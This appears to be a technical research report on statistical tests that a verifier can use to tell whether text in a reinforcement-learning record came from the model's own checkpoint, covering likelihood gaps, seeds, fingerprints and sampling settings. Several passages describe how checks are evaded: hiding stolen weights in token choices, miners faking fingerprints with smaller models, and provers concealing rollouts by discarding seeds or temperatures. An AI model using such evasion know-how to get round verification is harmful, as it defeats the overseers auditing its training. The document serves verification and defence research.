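Many of these experiments asked a model to continue a document, which is what a base model learns to do. Reinforcement learning usually starts later, in post-training, after the developer has begun to train the model to answer questions. Bao and colleagues found ChatGPT's texts easier to detect than those of GPT-3, a base model, with average AUROCs of 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.87 for GPT-3. They speculate that instruction tuning and human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens.

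Their scoring models were small substitutes, so this result does not directly apply to a Verifier, but the difference probably helps. A post-trained checkpoint tends to be more certain of its next token. If its probabilities no longer match how people write, it will assign low probability to many tokens in human text, and the gap will be clearly positive. The argument for an average gap of zero in base models does not apply either, since post-training has goals other than predicting human text. A Verifier may therefore separate human text from self-generated text in a reinforcement learning record more easily than the benchmarks suggest. This advantage may not extend to text from another post-trained model, which may be just as predictable.

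**Code and mathematics.** Hans and colleagues state that they did not investigate source code, and neither Fast-DetectGPT's main comparisons nor Radvand and colleagues' white-box experiments include it. The nearest evidence comes from technical prose. On text from ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.90 for answers to biomedical questions and 0.99 for both news articles and stories. On text from GPT-4, it had 0.85 for biomedical answers, 0.91 for news and 0.96 for stories.

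Code probably requires longer samples. If 200 tokens of code carry about as much variation as 30 tokens of prose, as suggested earlier, the 50 to 100 tokens needed for Wikipedia passages correspond to roughly 330 to 670 tokens of code. This is only a rough guess, but many exercise solutions are shorter than that. In mathematics, the derivation may provide more evidence than the answer, since a correct final number is the same from any source.

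**Long reasoning traces.** A model trained by reinforcement learning may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the texts in Radvand and colleagues' white-box experiments had 300 tokens. The extra length should make a gap easier to detect. With the standard deviation of 1.5 nats from the running example, the average over a 10,000-token trace has a standard error of 0.015 nats, so a gap of 0.05 nats would be detectable in a single trace. But the test would also detect harmless differences between the checkpoint and the weights that generated the trace. If a few training updates between the two shifted the expected gap by 0.05 nats, a strict test would reject a genuine rollout.

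People also rarely write out their reasoning at such length, so an external trace of this kind most likely comes from another model. The attribution experiment is therefore the closest evidence, and the comparisons with human text are not relevant. But the experiment's four models came from three families and differed in size and training data, whereas the outside model a Prover would most plausibly use could be closely related to the one in training.

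## Telling the preceding checkpoint from other models

Suppose the tutors drafted their solutions with the Prover's own public assistant, and the Prover bought the file without knowing this. The assistant and the model in training started from the same base model, so their outputs are similar. The Prover's label would be accurate because a different model generated the text, but the likelihood test might classify the file as self-generated.

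A test of this kind can only distinguish the preceding checkpoint from models that differ enough from it. Possible sources, from closest to furthest, include the preceding checkpoint itself, versions of the model from between two saved checkpoints or from some updates earlier, a sibling model trained from the same base, a copy trained by distillation, and an unrelated model. KL divergence per token puts all of them on one scale.

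### The token budget

The limit on total error that Radvand and colleagues proved also gives the least text that any test needs. For the false alarm and miss rates to sum to at most 2%, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-N \cdot \text{KL}}$ must be at most 0.02, and therefore

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 25}{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{3.2}{\text{KL}}$$

The limit was stated for independently drawn tokens, but the same inequality holds for two distributions over whole texts. The total divergence over a text is the sum of the expected divergences at its positions, so the budget applies to real language models if KL stands for the average divergence per token.

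Distinguishing the checkpoint from a source that differs from it by 0.1 nats per token takes at least 32 tokens. If the difference is 0.001 nats per token, it takes at least 3,200 tokens, or 16 solutions of 200 tokens each.

Even the best test, the likelihood ratio, needs more than this minimum. When the models are close, the ratio's logarithm grows by about KL per token in favour of the true source, with a variance of about twice the KL. For each error rate to be 1%, the expected total must be 2.33 standard deviations from zero:

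$$\frac{N \cdot \text{KL}}{\sqrt{2N \cdot \text{KL}}} = 2.33 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{10.8}{\text{KL}}$$

At 0.001 nats this comes to 10,800 tokens.

The entropy gap does not use the rival's probabilities, and at best it matches the likelihood ratio. Write the rival's probability for each token as $q(y) = p(y)(1 + h(y))$, where $h$ is small. The KL divergence is then about half the average of $h^2$, and the expected gap is the average of $h(y)$ times the token's surprisal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

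$$|\mathbb{E}[G]| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-token differences. In the running example $\sigma$ is 1.5 nats, so a rival at a distance of 0.001 nats can shift the gap by at most 0.067 nats. It reaches this maximum only if the two models rank the tokens identically and one is uniformly more confident than the other. Most pairs of models also differ in which tokens they prefer, and the entropy gap misses that part of the difference.

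### Measured distances

*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete measurements on this scale. Yu and colleagues measured the divergence between the model that generated the text and the model that trained on it. Their main experiments used on-policy distillation to train a 7-billion-parameter student model on mathematics problems. The teacher was a version of the same student that had gone through reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, but both generate text the same way.

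The table shows their measurements. The last two columns give the minimum number of tokens and the approximate number that the best test needs for an error rate of 1% each way.

| Source of the text | Model that scores it | KL, nats per token | Minimum tokens | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different software | Student in training | 0.0008 | 4,000 | 13,500 |
| Weights up to eight updates old | Student in training | 0.0028 | 1,150 | 3,900 |
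| Student after 200 updates of distillation | Its teacher | 0.048 | 67 | 225 |
| Untrained student | Student after 100 or 200 updates | 0.082 | 39 | 130 |
| Untrained student | Teacher (the RL-trained version) | 0.097 | 33 | 110 |

The first row is numerical noise. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model round differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for this separately from weight updates, and *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces it token by token along a solution by Qwen3-8B. When Yu and colleagues rescored text with the same software that had generated it, they still measured 0.0006 nats. The Verifier's scoring program would add a similar amount of noise, far too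 little to affect the verdict on a single solution.

Training systems usually use rollouts from recent checkpoints. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which every rollout came from a checkpoint at most two training steps behind the model it updated, and *Li²SAO* counts a rollout from one version back as on-policy. The lag can vary within a batch. In GRPO, a short response has to wait for the longest one in its group to finish while training continues to update the weights.

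At a lag of up to eight updates, a 200-token solution provides about 0.56 nats of evidence in total. By the limit above, the error rates of any test must sum to at least 29%, and even the best test's would sum to much more.

The number of updates between two checkpoints is a poor measure of how far apart they are, however. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) points out that the learning rate also determines how far the weights move during the lag. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that reuse their layers in a loop. In its run on grade-school mathematics, the divergence from the starting model grew from 0.013 in the first 20 updates to 0.084 in the last 20, while in a run on harder problems it reached only 0.003. In four other runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates. If these figures are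 averages per token, which is how training software normally logs them, a Verifier would need at least 16,000 tokens to distinguish the final model of such a run from its starting point.

Some methods deliberately reuse old rollouts. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO that generates text only four times during 4,096 updates. By the end of each stage, the model trains on rollouts from weights about 1,000 updates old. The Verifier should therefore score these rollouts under the checkpoint from the start of that stage. If the record lacks that checkpoint, the Verifier might classify genuine rollouts as external.

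Whether training stayed stable gives a rough limit on the distance between the generator and the current model. Yu and colleagues also ran two reinforcement learning methods with deliberately altered generators. REINFORCE failed at about 0.01 nats of mismatch and GRPO at about 0.05, while distillation tolerated 0.18. A run that succeeded without either method's usual corrections probably trained on text within a few hundredths of a nat of the current model. But their runs with unaltered generators did not measurably improve accuracy either, so this comparison shows when training collapses, not how well the model can learn. Corrections also raise the limit, and one of them, score centering, prevented the failure in both methods.

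**Compressed copies.** A compressed copy of a model can diverge from the original more than a sibling model does. Developers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to make generating text cheaper. Yu and colleagues compressed every layer of the 7-billion-parameter model this way and measured a divergence of 0.56 to 0.68 nats, several times that between the student and its RL-trained teacher. Almost all of the difference came from the first layer's attention cache, and keeping that cache in 16 bits reduced one recipe's estimated divergence from 0.52 to 0.0037. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed throughout, diverged by only about 0.01.

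A Prover could not easily disguise its rollouts with the worst of these recipes, because the compressed 7-billion-parameter model hardly ever solved a problem. Filtering for correct answers would have left almost no rollouts.

### Where the differences lie

Separating a model from its RL-trained version probably takes more than the few dozen tokens estimated from an average of 0.1 nats per token, because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities at only a few positions.

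*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Each trained version generated solutions to competition problems, and the researchers measured how much its probabilities at each token differed from the base model's. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence with a maximum of 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The differences were larger at the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

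Other comparisons had similar results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found consistently lower KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. *RAST* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter base model, given text from its RL-trained version, picked the same next token 95% of the time.

Suppose a sibling differs from the checkpoint by 1 nat, but only at 2% of positions. The average difference is 0.02 nats and the minimum length is 160 tokens, but only about three of those tokens would help distinguish the models, and some solutions of that length would contain none. With so few informative tokens, the normal approximation behind the 10.8 in the formula above is unreliable, so the Verifier should measure the error rates on samples from both models. It should also keep the opening of each response, which a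 short excerpt might leave out.

The figures in the table compare a model with its own descendant, not two siblings trained from the same base model. Small KL divergences behave like squared distances, so if two siblings each moved 0.1 nats away from the base model in unrelated directions, they would be about 0.2 nats apart. Siblings trained on similar tasks would be closer, and the tutors' assistant and the new model probably had much of their training in common.

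Distillation can also bring models closer. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 200 updates halved the distance between student and teacher, from 0.097 to 0.048 nats, but the two were already closely related. A student from another model family would start much further from the teacher. Radvand and colleagues' attribution experiment separated unrelated models with few errors at 300 tokens. It was least accurate on a Llama model whose predecessor was among the candidates.

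### What coarse resolution does to the verdict

For a single solution, the test's coarse resolution mostly helps the Verifier, which rarely has the exact weights that generated a rollout, only a checkpoint from shortly before or after. If the checkpoint and the generating weights are 0.003 nats apart, a 200-token solution still looks typical of the checkpoint, and the test classifies it correctly. A Prover therefore cannot escape detection just by letting its rollouts go slightly stale.

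The same tolerance causes false alarms for siblings. Unless the assistant is much more or less confident than the model in training, its solutions could have an entropy gap near zero, and the Verifier would conclude that the model in training had generated them. Scoring the file under the assistant's weights as well would help considerably. At 0.097 nats per token, a 200-token solution provides about 19 nats of evidence. If that evidence were spread evenly over the tokens, the best test would make each type of error about 0.1% of the time. The evidence is uneven, so the real error rates would be higher, but the Verifier has several thousand solutions to work with.

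Pooling evidence across a file removes the ambiguity between siblings, but it also makes small differences from the checkpoint detectable. In a file of 5,000 solutions, or a million tokens, a lag of eight updates gives about 2,800 nats of total evidence against an exact match, and even numerical noise contributes about 800. A test of whether the checkpoint generated the file exactly would therefore have enough data to reject every genuine batch of rollouts. The Verifier needs to test whether the source is close enough to the checkpoint, with a tolerance wide enough for ordinary lag and narrow enough to exclude siblings.

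The Verifier can set this tolerance from the committed record by generating new solutions with one saved checkpoint, scoring them under the next one, and measuring the gap. If the checkpoints are so far apart that this gap is as large as a sibling's, the record is too sparse for the Verifier to tell the preceding checkpoint from a sibling, however much text it has.

With a large batch, the Verifier can also compare the text's average surprisal under every earlier checkpoint. Expected surprisal is lowest under the model that generated the text, and under any other model it is higher by exactly that model's KL divergence from the generating model. With a million tokens, a divergence of 0.0028 nats is about 37 times the standard error of the comparison. The Verifier could therefore identify the source of a batch to within a few updates, if the Prover saved checkpoints that often.

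This profile is most informative when surprisal is lowest at a checkpoint earlier than the preceding one. If surprisal falls until step 400, then rises before the model trains on the text at step 900, this suggests that the text is an archive of the model's own samples from around step 400. A steady fall up to the preceding checkpoint is ambiguous, because human-written solutions also become easier to predict as the model learns mathematics. In that case the Verifier also needs the entropy gap. It must again leave out any checkpoint saved after the model trained on the text.

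Black-box tests of whether two models are the same have similar limits. According to *DiFR*, *Model Equality Testing* counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token, then checks whether texts from the same source match more often than texts from different sources. *DiFR* also reports that the rank test by Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 new responses per prompt and still could not reliably distinguish a model from its 8-bit version. These tests would be useful to a Verifier that can run the Prover's models but cannot read their probabilities, but anyone with the weights gets more evidence from the likelihoods.

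### When the source wants to be recognised

Companies that sell access to open models have the opposite problem to the Prover's. An honest company wants customers to be able to verify which model generated a response, so it can give them information that a training record would not normally contain.

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, uses the random seed, the number that fixes all the "random" choices made during generation. Many systems generate text with the Gumbel-max method:

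1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.
2. The software adds a random number to each score, drawn from a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution) and multiplied by the temperature.
3. It picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities.

With the seed, the customer can reproduce every random number in step 2. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished text, adds the same random numbers, and checks which token the copy would have picked. A position scores zero if that token matches the one in the text. Otherwise, its score is the difference between the two tokens' totals, up to a maximum. The customer averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs, including runs on other chips.

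The tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected a model compressed to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting that only the attention cache was stored in 8 bits was harder and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The experiments also included average surprisal (called cross-entropy), the closest available comparison with the likelihood test. It needs no seed, but it took about 5 to 10 times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as compression. The seller could also defeat it. When the researchers lowered the compressed model's temperature to 0.89, its average surprisal matched the genuine model's and detection fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. On the largest model, average surprisal did better than Token-DiFR in some cases when the baseline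 included honest runs on different hardware. It detected a rise in temperature from 1 to 1.1 and a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most probable. Token-DiFR could not reliably detect either.

The factor of 5 to 10 applies to detecting compression. Much more evidence is lost when determining which source generated a text. If the checkpoint generated the text with a known seed, a replay should reproduce almost every token. A different model, or the same model with a different seed, would produce that text only with its ordinary probability, so the evidence per token is roughly the text's entropy, 1.2 nats in the running example. Without the seed, the evidence per token is only the KL divergence between the candidates. That is a twelfth as much for a relative at a distance of 0.097 nats, and about 1/430 as much for weights eight updates old.

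In the most extreme example of this, *DiFR* tested text generated with the correct model but the wrong seed. On the largest model, Token-DiFR detected the wrong seed from 100 tokens with an AUROC of 0.9999. The KL divergence between the two sources is zero, so no test that sees only the text and the weights could tell them apart. By the entropy argument, a few tokens should have been enough. The method needed more, probably because many tokens in these texts were nearly certain whatever the seed, and because averaging capped scores discards some of the evidence.

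The seed also protects against a hostile generator if someone other than the generator controls the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's server and wants to steal the model's weights. The attacker could hide them in ordinary responses by choosing between plausible words according to a code. A filter that flags surprising messages would not catch this, because the attacker can use only likely words.

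But with a fixed seed, there is usually only one valid next token, so the attacker can encode little information in the choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues replay responses on a separate, trusted server and flag tokens that are unlikely given the seed. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they estimate that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic without being detected. This slows the theft by a factor of more than 200, so in their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

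A Prover concealing its rollouts controls both the generator and the seed. It can discard the seed after generating the text, and the training computation will contain no trace of it, so the Verifier has only the tokens.

### Fingerprints in decentralised reinforcement learning

Some projects train models on rollouts from volunteers or paid strangers, who have an incentive to submit text from a smaller, cheaper model. These projects need to check that the rollouts came from a particular checkpoint, which makes them the closest practical equivalents to the Verifier.

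TOPLOC, which the Prime Intellect 2 project used in such a run, takes a fingerprint of the model's internal state. According to *DiFR*, the generator records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and encodes them in about 8 bytes per token. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results.

Templar Research's *grail-v0*, an account of a similar project, describes a smaller fingerprint of 4 bytes per token. In this project, "miners" generate rollouts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and "validators" check a sample of them. For each position it checks, the validator calculates the fingerprint as follows:

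- It takes the 32 largest activations and rounds each one to one of 16 levels on a logarithmic scale, keeping the sign.
- It multiplies each rounded value by a random integer between −127 and 127 that both sides can derive, and adds up the results.
- It accepts the miner's sum if it is close enough to its own, allowing more room at later positions, where numerical differences accumulate.

A guess would succeed at one position about 0.16% of the time, so guessing correctly at all 16 positions the validator checks is practically impossible.

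Templar Research found that miners could cheat anyway. Some generated text with a small model, then ran it through the correct one to calculate the fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens to include a hint or the answer, so the model stopped reasoning early. The fingerprints were genuine in both cases because they show only that the correct model processed the text, not that it generated all of it.

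Fingerprints in a training record therefore can't show where a text came from. Training on a text requires running it through the current model, whoever wrote it, so a Prover could supply valid fingerprints for every human solution in the file. Nor would missing fingerprints prove that a solution wasn't self-generated.

Templar Research added a check on the text itself to catch these miners. The validator computes the probability that the correct checkpoint gives to each token and takes the 10th percentile, or sometimes the median. A smaller model produces more tokens that are very unlikely under the checkpoint, which lowers the 10th percentile. The validator also examines the start of the response separately to find altered openings.

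This is a cruder version of the likelihood test, without the entropy correction, and its operators trust it much less than the fingerprints. A miner that fails the fingerprint check is banned immediately for about two hours. A low percentile counts only as a warning, because honest rollouts sometimes produce one, and the miner is banned only when a significant share of its rollouts fail. The percentile check is also meant to catch much smaller models, which are easy to distinguish. Nothing in Templar Research's account suggests that it could tell the current checkpoint from a close sibling.

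### Clearing an honest Prover

The seed can still help in the case of the tutors. If the Prover claims that its public assistant generated the solutions, it wants the Verifier to be able to confirm this. It can hand over the assistant's weights, the prompts and the seeds from its server logs, and the Verifier can replay the generation. If the tokens match, the assistant generated the text, no matter how close its probabilities are to those of the model in training.

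A dishonest Prover might fake this by searching for a seed that makes the assistant reproduce a text from the checkpoint. For a 200-token solution with 1.2 nats of entropy per token, each attempt would succeed with probability about $e^{-240}$, so the search is hopeless. For a standard routine of 20 tokens with 0.2 nats each, the probability is about one in 55, and the Prover could find a suitable seed quickly. The Verifier should therefore accept seeds as proof only for solutions with enough entropy, and require the sampling software that the assistant normally uses, since custom software could encode the desired text in its "random" numbers.

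## Temperature, truncation and filtering

So far, the likelihood test has compared a text with samples drawn from the checkpoint's unchanged probabilities. Developers often adjust those probabilities before sampling, which can badly distort the test's results, although the Verifier can correct for most of the distortion. In reinforcement learning, developers may also choose which samples to train on, but choosing them by reward affects the test much less.

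Rinberg and colleagues describe the usual order of operations, in which the software divides the model's score for each token by a number called the temperature, may remove the least likely tokens, and then draws one of the remaining tokens with a seeded random number.

### Temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

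$$p_n^{(T)}(y) = \frac{p_n(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p_n(y')^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0 the software always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), lowering the temperature improves the quality of the text but reduces its variety.

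The checkpoint from the earlier example gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and has an entropy of 1.04 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Text sampled at this temperature has an average surprisal of 0.92 nats under the original probabilities, so the expected entropy gap is −0.12. At a temperature of 2, the average surprisal is 1.10 nats and the expected gap is +0.06.

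The direction is always the same. Write $\beta = 1/T$. The expected surprisal of a token sampled at this temperature changes with $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^{(T)}}[-\ln p_n(y)] = -\text{Var}_{p^{(T)}}(\ln p_n(y))$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the expected surprisal falls as $\beta$ rises, and it equals the entropy at $\beta = 1$. The gap is therefore negative at temperatures below 1 and positive above 1, unless all the available tokens are equally probable. Close to $T = 1$ it is approximately

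$$\mathbb{E}[G] \approx \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

In the running example $\sigma^2$ is 2.25 and a solution has 200 tokens. The last column of the table below gives the share of self-generated solutions that the Verifier would wrongly clear if it cleared every solution with a standardised score above 2.33. These figures use the approximation above and assume that the spread of the scores does not change.

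| Temperature | Expected gap (nats) | Expected score | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −2.4 | practically none |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1.1 | +0.20 | +1.9 | 34% |
| 1.2 | +0.38 | +3.5 | 89% |

Low temperatures cause errors in the other approach, in which the Verifier attributes a text to the checkpoint only if the text's gap is close to zero. If the Verifier required a score between −2 and 2, it would classify about 64% of the solutions sampled at temperature 0.9 as external.

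The statistic is so sensitive because it is the standard test of whether the temperature is 1. By the derivative given earlier, each token's surprisal changes with $\beta$ at the rate $z_n - H_n$ when $\beta = 1$, so the text's log likelihood has slope $-\sum_n (z_n - H_n)$ and curvature $-\sum_n v_n$ there. A score test divides the slope by the square root of minus the curvature, which gives $-S$, the standardised entropy gap with its sign reversed. For a small change of temperature in a known direction, no other test with the same error rate on unaltered samples detects it more often.

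In the running example, text sampled at a temperature of 0.9 diverges from the checkpoint by about 0.014 nats per token, five times as much as with a lag of eight updates. Even a temperature of 0.99 would be detectable at three standard errors with about 39,000 tokens, or some 200 solutions. A Verifier that assumes the wrong temperature could therefore reject an entire file of genuine rollouts.

### Fitting the temperature

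If the record states the temperature, the Verifier can compute both surprisal and entropy from $p_n^{(T)}$, and the theory applies as before. A Prover that files rollouts under a false label will conceal the temperature too, so the Verifier has to estimate it. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat T$ solves

$$\sum_n \ln p_n(y_n) = \sum_n \sum_y p_n^{(\hat T)}(y) \ln p_n(y)$$

In other words, it is the temperature at which the text's total log probability equals the total the model would produce on average. In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) derives the equivalent condition for the model's raw scores. He had models from several families, with up to 14 billion parameters, each generate ten 200-token texts at temperatures from nearly 0 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1. When the same model generated and scored a text, the estimate was usually close to the true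 temperature.

The temperature estimate was less accurate at both ends of the range. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so a Verifier cannot tell from the text which one the software used. This hardly matters, because the Verifier only needs to know that the text is close to greedy. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at high temperatures.

Fitting the temperature uses up the entropy gap. If the Verifier recalculates surprisal and entropy at $\hat T$, their totals are equal by construction, whoever wrote the text. It therefore needs other evidence to test what remains:

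- It can apply the rank test described earlier to the adjusted probabilities. This still exposes the source in the blind-spot example, whose fitted temperature is 1. Fitting makes the usual critical values slightly wrong, so the Verifier should recompute them by generating texts at $\hat T$ and fitting each one again.
- It can fit one temperature to the whole file and test each solution against it. With a million tokens, the standard error of the estimate would be below 0.001 in the running example, so the entropy gap of a single solution remains informative.

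The second method relies on the Prover using one setting throughout. It can expose a file that mixes sources or settings, but the fitted temperature is weak evidence of the source. Mikhaylovskiy scored 300 texts from each of nine existing collections with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The average fitted temperature ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for news and jokes. Averages near 1 are expected from a model trained to predict such text. The Python texts varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.15, though some of that may be estimation error, since code carries less information per token.

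Fitting the temperature also reduces the power of the Verifier's test. Mikhaylovskiy found that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models tended to overestimate the temperature of other models' text, which he attributes to their narrower probability distributions. A checkpoint in the middle of reinforcement learning might likewise assign tutors' solutions a temperature of 1.5, which would be evidence that it didn't generate them. An unrestricted fit would discard this evidence, but a Verifier that limits the fit to temperatures a Prover might plausibly use would conclude that the solutions came from elsewhere.

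Text quality suggests an upper limit on the sampling temperature. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at several temperatures. The texts' average perplexity was 11 at a temperature of 0.9, 38 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1, compared with 14 for human texts. They describe much of the output at temperatures above 1 as nonsensical. A grader would reject most solutions like that, though a stronger model may still produce usable text at higher temperatures.

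### Truncation

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases the software rescales the remaining probabilities. Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with $k = 1$.

Truncation removes the tokens with the highest surprisal, so the text has a negative entropy gap under the original probabilities. Computing surprisal and entropy from the truncated probabilities restores an expected gap of zero. Mudireddy and colleagues did this in their experiments, which used $k = 100$.

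Truncation also gives the Verifier a second test. If the software used top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$, every token of the text must lie inside the allowed set. If 3% of the tokens in external solutions would fall outside this set, independently of one another, a 300-token external text stays inside with probability $0.97^{300}$, or about 0.0001. The same text might have an entropy gap of zero and pass the basic test.

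Greedy decoding allows an even stricter test, because every token must be the checkpoint's most likely one. If a tutor chose that token 90% of the time, a 200-token solution would pass with a probability below one in a billion. The test applies to methods such as STaR, which generated its solutions greedily.

The power of this test depends on how often external tokens fall outside the set. If only 0.5% do, as might happen with routine code, a 200-token solution stays entirely inside the set 37% of the time. The tokens outside the set may also cluster in a few unusual solutions, in which case more solutions contain none.

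In principle, a single token to which a model gives zero probability proves that the model did not generate the text, as Radvand and colleagues note. Mudireddy and colleagues avoided these zeros when they scored external text. If a token fell outside the top 100, they put it on the list in place of the least probable token. This made the entropy comparison possible but discarded the evidence from truncation.

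The Verifier needs a margin because its checkpoint may differ slightly from the weights that generated the text. A token that ranked 50th at generation might rank 52nd in the Verifier's copy. If the Prover used $k = 50$, the Verifier could count only tokens outside its top 100 and use samples from a neighbouring checkpoint to measure how often such tokens occur in genuine rollouts.

The Verifier may not know $k$ or $p$, but it can estimate them from a large file. For each token, it calculates the rank and the total probability of all higher-ranked tokens. Under top-k sampling, the lowest-ranked token in the file has rank $k$, and under top-p sampling, the total always stays below $p$. A million tokens of human text would show no such sharp limit. The limit for top-p depends on the temperature, which the software applies first, so the Verifier has to estimate $p$ and the temperature together.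 *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) considers the harder problem of recovering these settings without the model's weights.

Other sampling rules require similar corrections. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less probable, which tends to raise the text's surprisal. Since the penalty depends only on the preceding text, the Verifier can recalculate it at every position and fit its strength as it would fit a temperature. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy. Its texts should have small gaps, but their scores would vary less across a file than those of ordinary samples, which could reveal the method.

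### Missing context

The test also assumes that the Verifier scores each text using the same context the model had when generating it. A developer may have used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and left it out of the training record. In that case, the capybara problem described earlier recurs.

Suppose a system prompt told the model to write its comments in Spanish, and its solutions are scored without that prompt. The first Spanish word might have a surprisal of 8 nats, but later ones would be much less surprising because the first comment makes Spanish predictable. If the missing prompt adds 10 nats in total, the score of a 200-token solution rises by about 0.5, which is harmless. A prompt that dictated many unrelated details could add 49 nats, and about half the solutions would then exceed the threshold of 2.33 and be misclassified as external.

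One remedy is to leave out the start of each text, where a missing prompt usually matters most. Radvand and colleagues suggest this for experiments in which a person wrote the first 30 tokens. But this leaves few tokens to test in short solutions, and a model tends to differ most from its siblings at the start of a response.

Alternatively, the Verifier can collect possible prompts from the Prover's code, logs and public products, and score the solution under each one. If it clears a solution only when the text is implausible under every candidate, the miss rate for unaltered samples stays at 1%, provided the true prompt is among the candidates. However, an honest Prover's external text then has more chances to resemble the checkpoint's output. With 100 candidates, the rate at which external solutions remain under suspicion could rise by up to a hundredfold, though by much less if the candidates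 are similar.

### Evidence from detection benchmarks

Most measurements of how sampling settings affect detection come from detectors of machine-written text. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report the largest collection in *RAID*. They generated more than 6 million texts with 11 models in eight subject areas, using greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 1, and repeated both with a repetition penalty where the model allowed it. They tested 12 detectors at a false alarm rate of 5%.

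All types of detector did better on greedy text than on sampled text, and a repetition penalty lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, for example, Binoculars detected every greedy text by GPT-4 but only 0.1% of the texts that the Mistral model sampled with a repetition penalty.

Radvand and colleagues ran their entropy-gap test on about 5.9 million machine-written texts from this collection. They assumed the generating model was unavailable and scored every text with a Falcon model of about 1 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts the test detected at a 5% false alarm rate, with Binoculars' result in brackets.

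| Generator | Greedy | Greedy, penalty | Sampled | Sampled, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat models | 99.4 (99.9) | 86.4 (86.6) | 97.9 (99.7) | 62.2 (60.6) |
| Open base models | 90.8 (99.9) | 84.0 (62.3) | 54.0 (72.4) | 73.3 (0.6) |
| Closed chat models | 96.4 (99.2) | – | 70.2 (92.1) | – |
| Closed base models | 94.4 (99.0) | – | 86.3 (95.0) | – |

The low figure for sampled text from open base models fits the theory, because samples at a temperature of 1 and human writing should both have a near-zero average gap between surprisal and entropy under a well-trained base model. When the generator used a repetition penalty, the test caught more of this text, but Binoculars caught almost none. This may be because the penalty often raises surprisal more than entropy, which moves the gap away from the human average. A one-sided detector may then mistake the text for human writing.

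These figures come from a substitute scoring model, for which even unaltered samples have no known expected gap. They therefore measure only how much machine-written and human text differ in general, not how well a Verifier would do with the preceding checkpoint. The scoring model also could not correct for the sampling settings.

Dubois and colleagues came closer to the Verifier's situation by using the generating model to score the text. They generated versions of 2,000 human texts with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 37 combinations of sampling settings. The detectors used that model and its instruction-tuned version. As in *RAID*, the detectors did not have the prompts. The table shows the AUROC for some of the settings.

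| Sampling setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Top-k, $k = 50$ | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Top-k, $k = 1000$ | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

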